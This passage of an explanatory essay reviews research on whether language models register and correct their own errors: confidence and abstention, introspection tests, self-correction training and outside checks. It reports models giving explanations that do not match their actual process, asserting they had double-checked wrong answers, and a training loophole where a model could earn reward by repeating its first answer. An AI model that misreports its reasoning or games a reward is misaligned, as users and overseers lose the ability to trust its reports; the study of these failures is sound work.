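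Showing that confidence affects a model's decisions is also different from showing that the model registers its errors. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, and it gave 300 right answers instead of 637. If it had declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong, it would have lost far fewer right answers. In Gemma, a probe of the activity just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.59, and Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that further information about correctness affected its decisions. Orgad's team probed the answer itself and used different questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

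### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

The evidence on stated confidence seems to point the other way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. As with Kalai's penalties, answering raises the expected score only above a certain confidence, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 points and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100. Telling them to base the decision on their stated confidence made hardly any difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of only 51% when penalties were high, so by its own figures it should have declined most questions.

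Wang and colleagues conclude that models "know" they might be wrong but do not act on it. They applied the rule above to each model's stated confidence and calculated what the model would have scored by following it. Every model would have done better on the hard questions. GPT-5-nano's average score, divided by the size of the stakes, would have risen from −0.69 to −0.004.

But all ten averages were below zero, and a model that declined every question would have scored zero. The improvement may therefore come mostly from declining more often, with stated confidence doing little to identify the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points, so it gave no useful warning that the model was wrong.

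The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kumaran's team tested whether models decline the questions they are least sure of, while Wang's team tested whether models decline more often when errors are penalized more heavily. A model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still set its confidence threshold for answering far too low.

The instructions differed as well. Kumaran's team told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and when the team later stated a confidence threshold outright, the models declined more often as the threshold rose. Wang's models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. Even Kumaran's results depended on the wording. Gemma hardly responded to the first version of the threshold instruction, so Kumaran's team tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. They left Llama 3.1 70B out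 of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

A later paper by the same lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later commit to its answer much better than whether the answer was right. This was also true of four reasoning models. On this account, "I'm 90% sure" means something closer to "I'm ready to go with this answer". A user who asks a chat model how sure it is would then learn whether it is likely to keep its answer, but little about whether the answer is right.

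### Detecting an implanted idea

A model's reports about its own activity are hard to judge without knowing what that activity represents. To get around this problem, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in 2025 found the pattern of activity that goes with a known concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To pass, the model had to say yes, name the concept before its own words could reveal it, and remain coherent.

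Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept about 20% of the time with the best settings, and rarely reported an injection when there was none. These correct reports are hard to explain by chance, because the model had to name the concept. But older Claude models did worse, and Lindsey concluded that failures of introspection remain the norm.

An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models. The model passed none of 400 trials and gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Llama wrote normally under weak injections but did not mention the concept, and under strong ones it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. The researcher tried only two concepts and ran a compressed version of the model, so he or she may have missed the ability. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every sufficiently large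 chat model has it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what a pass would mean. A model might notice that something is odd without noticing that anyone has altered its activity. To separate the two, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, while they left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected some real injections with very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often reported the prompted obsession as an injection too. They still couldn't tell the two apart when the researchers offered "manipulation by text" as a third answer. (These models only had to say whether there had been an injection, which is why Llama could succeed here and its larger relative could fail Lindsey's stricter test.)

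Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own internal activity and has to label new ones. A classifier given only the input words did as well as the model, so success doesn't require access to internal activity. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

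Their standard for introspection requires a report to depend on something that the input alone does not reveal, and to come from a process that represents the model's own state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds some level would meet the first requirement but not the second.

A signal that detected only that something was odd would help catch false claims if it occurred when a model made something up, even if it didn't count as introspection. Lindsey's and Singh's experiments don't show whether models have such a signal, because they tested whether models detect implanted concepts, not errors.

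Training may give models some knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had information about itself that the second lacked. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and a model could gain it by working out its answer to the hypothetical and describing that answer.

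*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) looked for the ability in models without this special training, using judgements about language, and found no good evidence of it. The paper also notes that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models differ.

### Explanations that do not match the process

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

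Schoolbooks teach this method, and Claude's training text must contain many descriptions of it. The method also gives 95, so no one could have told from the answer that the explanation was wrong. The tracing relies on a simplified copy of the network and may miss some steps. But if it is roughly right, Claude's account was a plausible reconstruction, like the reasons people gave for choosing a pair of stockings. ChatGPT's claim about what it had meant by tequila's sugar content may also have been a reconstruction.

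A model's explanation of a mistake can also sound perceptive even when the model is no more reliable. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. When the models saw the texts without any background, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, and stated the highest average confidence, 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 67%.

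Lee then revealed the authors and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek, the least accurate model, named its own stereotyping most often, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations. No other model did so in more than 18.

A model that makes more mistakes has more to explain, which could account for some of the difference but not all of it, because GPT-4o was right only 25% of the time and used such a word in 2 of 114 explanations. DeepSeek's diagnosis may also have been correct. Each conversation was separate, so naming the stereotype in one could not improve the next, and Lee did not test whether it would help with a second attempt in the same conversation. The study used only three texts, chosen because they went against expectations, so the ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere.

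### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If models report their errors badly, developers could train them to do it better. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to estimate their chance of being right before answering a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the estimates and accuracy was 0.04 without training and 0.73 on new topics after training.

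The researchers wanted to know what the models had learned, so they compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* the entropy of the model's probabilities. If a model spreads its probability evenly, consistency is 0, and if it gives everything to one option, consistency is 1.

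Suppose a model assigns a 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A model that uses consistency as a guide to accuracy will therefore be equally confident in both cases.

Models' trained confidence followed their accuracy on questions similar to those in training, but on less similar questions it more closely followed how consistently they chose the same answer. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on other arithmetic, but on science and medicine their confidence mainly reflected how strongly they favoured an option. One model trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics was often far too confident when it reliably chose a wrong answer.

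This fits Orgad's results. A probe trained on one task could find errors on that task, but on a different task it seldom found them better than the output probabilities did, and those probabilities also determine consistency. In both studies, the ability to recognise confident errors hardly extended beyond the kind of question used in training.

Yax and colleagues suggest that this may be a basic limit. A model can learn a false statement from its training text as firmly as a true one, and the two may then look the same internally. Their models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones may do better. A reasoning model can also check an answer by working it out another way, and a different result can reveal an error that the first answer alone would not.

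A model trained to report when its answers are inconsistent would probably miss an error like Gemini's belief that the year was 2024, because Gemini held that belief consistently. It would have a better chance of catching claims like ChatGPT's about tequila, which changed from reply to reply and which ChatGPT could contradict when asked directly, but only if it checked each claim separately from the conversation that had led to it.

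### Should a model obey its own doubts?

A model that registers a possible error should not always withdraw its answer. Agolli describes an AI agent that correctly finds a security flaw in software. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations of this type usually go wrong, but doesn't identify any mistake. The agent accepts that its conclusion is probably unjustified, but it may not have to give the conclusion up.

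Epistemic akrasia is philosophers' term for believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. It sounds irrational, and an obvious design rule is for the agent to drop any conclusion that its own assessment rejects. Agolli calls this rule the veto. The best argument for it is practical, since obeying every warning works better than ignoring them all if warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong.

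Agolli accepts this argument for an agent that can't tell whether its reasoning is sound, but argues that some AI systems might be able to. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion might use an internal signal of sound reasoning that the system's self-assessment can't access. Suppose 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning, and 900 of the warnings are correct, so 900 conclusions rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a conclusion earns a point if its reasoning is good and loses a point if its reasoning is bad, while giving one up scores nothing. The signal is present for 95% of the conclusions with good reasoning and 5% of those with bad reasoning.

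| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Following the signal works better than either obeying or ignoring every warning. Agolli then gives the self-assessment some additional information, such as the result of an imperfect check. The self-assessment is then correct about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but using it as a veto would still lower the score. Of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, it rejects 101, including 57 that are well-founded. Removing those 101 would leave 38 good conclusions and one bad one, and the score would fall from 50 to 37.

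A self-assessment can therefore be right 92% of the time overall but wrong in most of the cases where the veto would make a difference. Those cases are atypical because the signal of sound reasoning is present in them.

The self-assessment is still useful as a reason to check. Of the 101 conclusions with a negative self-assessment, 44 are wrong, compared with one of the 39 with a positive one. If the agent reported all 101 without checking, it would gain 57 − 44 = 13 points. If each check deducts 0.2 points and always shows whether the conclusion is correct, checking all 101 would gain 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8 points. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment should lead to a closer look, and that the veto needs separate evidence that it improves results.

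The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes a very good signal. Its AUC would be 0.95, compared with 0.85 for Orgad's probe on trivia. The example has nine times as many ill-founded conclusions as well-founded ones, so following the signal beats giving up every conclusion only if the signal is more than nine times as common among the well-founded ones. A signal present for 85% of the well-founded conclusions and 15% of the ill-founded ones has an AUC of 0.85, but following it would score 85 − 135 = −50. A graded signal with the same AUC might still help a little if the agent kept only the conclusions with the very highest scores.

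It is also unclear whether a signal of this kind exists. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured a signal of sound reasoning. Orgad's probes and Kumaran's confidence measures concern whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. No one has shown that such a signal guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment. The argument describes a possible system, but no current model is known to fit it.

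There is better evidence that obeying vague doubts can do harm. In Huang's experiments, GPT-3.5 abandoned many right answers on common-sense questions just because the researchers asked it to review them. But Agolli's argument does not justify shallow repair. Woodside's objection was a specific fact, which ChatGPT accepted, rather than a general warning about its reasoning. Agolli gives a similar example, in which an agent decides that someone paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although the numbers in that ledger are not unique. When the assessment finds a specific flaw and nothing else supports the conclusion, the agent should withdraw the conclusion.

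### What result would decide the question

None of these experiments examined a model during a shallow repair. Doing so would require many conversations in which an open model made a false claim of its own and a user objected. Researchers could then train a probe on errors about some topics and test it on others, reading the model's activity both at the false claim and in its reply to the objection.

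The test would also need to include true claims of similar difficulty that users had challenged. Otherwise, the probe might detect only that a question was hard or that a user had objected. It would also need Singh's control, a classifier given the text but not the model's activity. If the probe did no better than this classifier and the output probabilities, there would be no evidence that the model had registered its error beyond what its output probabilities show.

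If the probe did better, the next step would be to strengthen the signal without changing the text. If the model then withdrew more of its false claims but no more of its true ones, that would be strong evidence that it had registered the errors but the signal had been too weak to affect the reply. If it withdrew both kinds more often, the researchers would only have made it more doubtful in general. If its replies did not change, the probe would have found information that the model contains but does not use.

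Testing Agolli's argument would require both true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false conclusions reached by good reasoning from misleading information, to separate sound reasoning from correct answers. Agolli proposes two interventions on these examples. The first, changing the internal signal, should alter which conclusions the model keeps but not how it assesses them. The second, changing the evaluator's track record, should alter the assessment but not which conclusions the model keeps when the signal is strong. The signal would also have to identify sound reasoning among the conclusions the model's own assessment rejects, because the veto would act only on those.

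## Do better models, training or outside checks remove the failure?

Many of the experiments so far used models that their developers have since replaced. One view is that shallow repair will fade as models get more questions right. Another is that better models will make fewer mistakes but still persist in the ones they make.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, and *d* the share of wrong answers that the model keeps after a valid objection. The share of answers that are wrong and stay wrong is then e × d. If a new model lowers *e* from 20% to 2% while *d* rises from 25% to 50%, that share falls from 5% to 1%. Users are much better off overall, but the model is less likely to withdraw a mistake that someone has caught, and ordinary tests miss this because they measure only *e*.

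### Alice's brother

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models of the time on several versions of this problem. GPT-4o got 65% right on average and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models scored below 20%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the numbers in the problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. The models could usually give the number of girls in the family, which is the same as the correct answer to the problem, so they could do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl.

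Many of the wrong answers included assurances that they were correct. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints one answer stating that Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, concluding that he has four, and adding that the model had double-checked its logic and found no mistakes. Cohere's Command R+ supported some of its wrong answers with remarks about non-binary gender. When the researchers urged some models to recheck their answers, the models responded with enthusiastic agreement, but most failed to find the mistake.

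Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the problem became public and solved nearly every version, but it did much worse on a new problem with the same structure, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the model's training data included the original problem. To test whether this could cause such a gap, they trained a small Llama model on the original problem. Its score on most versions of that problem rose from almost zero to almost 100%, but it still did badly on the new one. A better score on a famous puzzle may therefore reflect practice with that puzzle, as with the car wash test.

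Reasoning models did better even on less familiar versions. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), the journal version of the study, includes a problem about Alice's friends instead of her siblings. DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right on average, but changing only the numbers could move its score from nearly 100% to about 20%. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), medium-sized reasoning models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models clearly beat the largest ordinary chat models, but their scores still varied with the numbers.

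More recent results on other puzzles show that *e* can fall quickly. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles of a sudoku variant called Snowflake in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, in under a minute. The two sets of puzzles differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

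The best models still make mistakes. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), from November, compared nine models on 255 puzzles written by people. GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, and all nine models failed on the same 17 puzzles. *BrainBench* (2026), published in March, tested eight leading models on brainteasers that people find easy, and the best model got 80.3% right. These scores don't show what a model does when someone points out a mistake.

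### Are the remaining errors harder?

Yin Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* splits correction into the abilities to detect a wrong solution, locate the faulty step and repair it. Three models each attempted 500 multi-step school mathematics problems, and Li tested each model on its own errors. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of errors that three reviews would fix if each had the same chance of success as the first.

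| Model | Right at first | Errors | Fixed by one review | Fixed within three rounds | Expected from three equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 17% | 20% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 27% | 68% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 29% | 61% | 64% |

The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer slips, which leaves a larger share of deeper errors, such as misreading the problem.

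The single-review results are weak evidence for this. DeepSeek fixed five of its 30 errors, and fixing eight would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The three-round results are more convincing. The two weaker models did about as well as expected from repeated chances, while DeepSeek fixed only one more error than in the single review. DeepSeek would evidently make most of its errors again.

Li also reported that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. However, each model classified its own errors, and the percentages seem to come from only eight or nine errors per model (DeepSeek's 44%, 33% and 22% match 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9).

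Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. In the location test, Li gave each model its own guess about where the error was. GPT-3.5 and Claude then fixed a smaller share of errors, probably because many of the guesses were wrong. Li writes in the abstract that such hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's share rose from 17% to 27%.

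Even if stronger models do fix a smaller share of their errors, they may not be worse at correction, because more of their remaining errors may be of a kind that is hard to fix. Suppose a model makes 80 slips, of which it can fix 30%, and 20 misunderstandings, of which it can fix 5%. It fixes 25 of its 100 errors. A better model avoids 70 of the slips but fixes each kind of error at the same rate. It fixes three of ten slips and one of 20 misunderstandings, or 13% of its 30 errors. The overall correction rate has nearly halved, but the number of uncorrected errors has fallen from 75 to 26.

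Harder errors can explain why a model fails to find a mistake by itself, but they explain much less about the tequila conversation, in which Woodside supplied the relevant fact and ChatGPT agreed with it. Nobody has measured whether *d* is rising or falling in such cases.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training a model on examples of correction often fails to teach it to correct itself, and Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, told it that there might be an error in its solution, and let it answer again. Before any special training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

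They then trained it on its own successful corrections. Its accuracy still fell, from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second, because every training example showed a changed answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same stopped the fall, but the second attempt was only 0.4 points better than the first. Another version, trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, gained 1.8 points on the second attempt. With unchanged right answers added to its training, it gained nothing, and none of its answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

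A second problem is that training changes the errors a model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on the answers it currently gives. But the model can earn a simple reward for right answers by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it, without learning to correct anything.

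The method that Kumar's team developed, SCoRe, closes this loophole in two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then improve its score only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and there is a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

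The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points between its first and second answers. After SCoRe training, it rose by about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from eliminating the original loss. The improvement is still real, since the model wasn't told whether its first answer was right.

DeepSeek took a simpler approach with R1, released in January 2025. It rewarded correct final answers to problems that a computer could mark, and let the model write working of any length. DeepSeek didn't have to specify when the model should correct a mistake, because if rechecking a step led to more correct answers, the reward made rechecking more common. An early version, trained this way without any example solutions, began to recheck its work unprompted.

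Later methods train checking more directly. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* describes S²R, which trains verification and correction separately, and ReVISE, which teaches a model to verify its own answers. The paper concludes from this research that the training works because of feedback on whether the answer was right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) collects a model's own solutions, marks them automatically and rewards the model for judging them correctly. The method also balances the training examples, because a model that is right 90% of the time could otherwise score 90% by approving everything. Training only on these judgements also made the model better at solving problems.

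All these methods depend on a reliable way to grade answers, which exists for mathematics and code but not for most conversations. OpenAI described this difficulty when it launched ChatGPT. The methods also train a model to review its work in general, and a model could do this well but still handle a user's specific objection badly.

Comparisons between trained models can also mislead. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark, reports that training with the SuperCorrect method raised a Qwen model's score on mathematics problems by 28 points. On two other tests, however, it compares models built on four different networks with a single baseline figure, so the gains there include differences between the networks. The same may be true of the 28-point gain.

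### When a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, suggest that earlier studies disagree because reviewing an answer helps on some tasks but not others. They asked five models to review their own answers without outside help on tasks that involved checking explicit constraints, re-examining a chain of reasoning, or comparing strategies in word games.

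Their clearest example of the first kind is SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The model gets a formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)" and must decide which letters are true so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check one bracket at a time. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. "Right answers lost" is the share of initially right answers that the review made wrong, calculated from the published figures. (Gemini Pro is version 3 on SAT and 2.5 on the expert questions.)

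| Model | SAT, before and after review | Right answers lost | Expert questions, before and after review | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | under 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | under 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

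On SAT, the models fixed many wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. Every score also rose on the expert questions, but Claude Haiku abandoned about three quarters of its right answers there. Its score still rose because it had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones that a change might fix, sometimes by luck.

The other tasks fell between these extremes. In a set of varied reasoning tasks, reviewing helped more on those that two language models rated as having easier-to-verify answers or needing more reasoning. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while Gemini 3 Pro's score rose.

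Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a longer first attempt, so some of the gains may come from the extra work on the problem. Still, the SAT results show that a model can find its own errors when it has a specific check to carry out. The tequila contradiction should be one of these errors, so asking ChatGPT whether its two statements about sugar could both be true would probably have worked better than asking it to review its answer.

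In CorrectBench, models that were already accurate had less to gain. Reviewing hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's scores, which were among the best from the start. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that began much lower on several tests, improved considerably on most of them.

### What an outside check adds

A model that rereads its answer can do more work on the problem, but it still relies on the knowledge that produced the answer. If it assumes that the year is 2024 when it answers, it will probably assume the same when it checks. A test, a source or a calculator gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

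Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. After an answer passes a check,

odds that it is right = earlier odds × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong).

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and two kinds of check each pass 95% of the right answers. If the model rereads its own answers and passes 90% of the wrong ones, because it repeats its mistakes, an answer that passes has an 81% chance of being right, up from 80%. If an outside test passes only 10% of the wrong answers, an answer that passes has a 97% chance of being right.

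CorrectBench tested Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on what went wrong and tries again, with and without outside tools. Without tools, Reflexion lowered average accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six tests and barely changed it on the sixth. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six by 2 to 8 points. However, Reflexion's designers meant it to use tools, so the version without them was at a disadvantage.

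Tie and colleagues conclude that outside help generally gives larger gains, but much of that difference comes from Reflexion. Without Reflexion's tool-free version, methods with outside help do better on average on four of the seven tests, and methods without such help do better on the other three. In a closer comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 41% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones when it wrote and answered its own checking questions. It did modestly better when it looked for outside evidence, fixing 47% and spoiling 4.5%.

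A very simple outside check can catch some errors. When the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 solved puzzles in October, each returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always with a row of 29 characters instead of 30. A short program could count the characters and reject every malformed grid.

A proof checker does this for mathematics. The author writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, however confident or well written the explanation is. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, but this is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

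On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long argument, but a proof checker will reject any step that depends on it. According to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer could check, so readers don't have to check those formal proofs line by line.

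OpenAI fully corrected the error by withdrawing the manuscripts instead of reinterpreting the claims. An outside check can't guarantee a full correction in a conversation. It can show that a claim is false, but the model still has to accept the result and change its answer. Gemini sometimes didn't accept search results, and ChatGPT didn't change its answer in the tequila example.

### Why the user is a weak check

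In most conversations, only the user can object. Woodside happened to know about tequila, but people usually ask questions because they don't know the answer.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effects of wrong AI advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

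In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect held even when the advice appeared automatically in the last experiment, where people declined 35% of the time without it and 1% with it.

The second experiment also measured confidence. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those who could use AI were right 10% of the time and had an average confidence of 76, compared with 28% and 30 for those who couldn't. Other people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among them, AI access lowered accuracy from 33% to 17% and raised confidence from 38 to 74. Payment made people ask for advice less often, but those with AI access still almost never declined to answer.

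These experiments show that a fluent wrong answer can remove the doubt that would lead someone to check it. They don't show how much harm AI advice does on average, because the researchers made sure that the advice was wrong, and they didn't have people argue with the AI. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often got all but the hardest question right, but if errors become rarer, users will have even less reason to be suspicious.

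### Checking a suspect answer

The evidence supports a procedure for anyone who suspects that a chat model is wrong. No study has tested the steps together.

1. Start a fresh conversation. This removes the earlier answer that the model might try to stay consistent with. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models rejected most of their own false justifications in a new conversation. Gemma also changed its answer much more often when it couldn't see its first one. Include any facts the model needs, because it may miss a contradiction if it sees only part of the material, as GPT-5 did in the *VISTA* tests. Leave out the disputed conclusion for now.

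2. Ask for a new derivation before showing the model the old answer, preferably by a different route. Asking the same question repeatedly isn't enough, because a model can make the same mistake most of the time. On some versions of the Alice problem, GPT-4o's most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error. The models did much better when asked how many girls were in the family.

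3. Present the original claim as someone else's and ask whether it is right. Models recovered from planted errors much more often when a user seemed to have made them, and Tsui found a similar gap outside mathematics, in logic and object-tracking problems. The benefit is much smaller for errors that models make themselves, so a model's approval at this step means little. Keep the wording neutral, since models often give way when a question implies that something is wrong.

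4. If the claim turns out to be false, trace what depended on it. List the conclusions that used it and ask for each to be worked out again. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a system that looked for the faulty step, went back and tried again from there fixed 10.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of right ones. At those rates, it raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the answers were right to begin with. Use this step after finding an error, and don't apply it to every answer.

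5. Consult an outside source. Run the code, do the sum on a calculator, or look up the fact in a source that the model didn't write. When the answer matters, do this even if the model passes every other step, because a model with a false belief can repeat it consistently in every new conversation. For the claim about tequila, a nutrition table would be enough. If there is no suitable source or test, treat the answer as uncertain however sure the model sounds.
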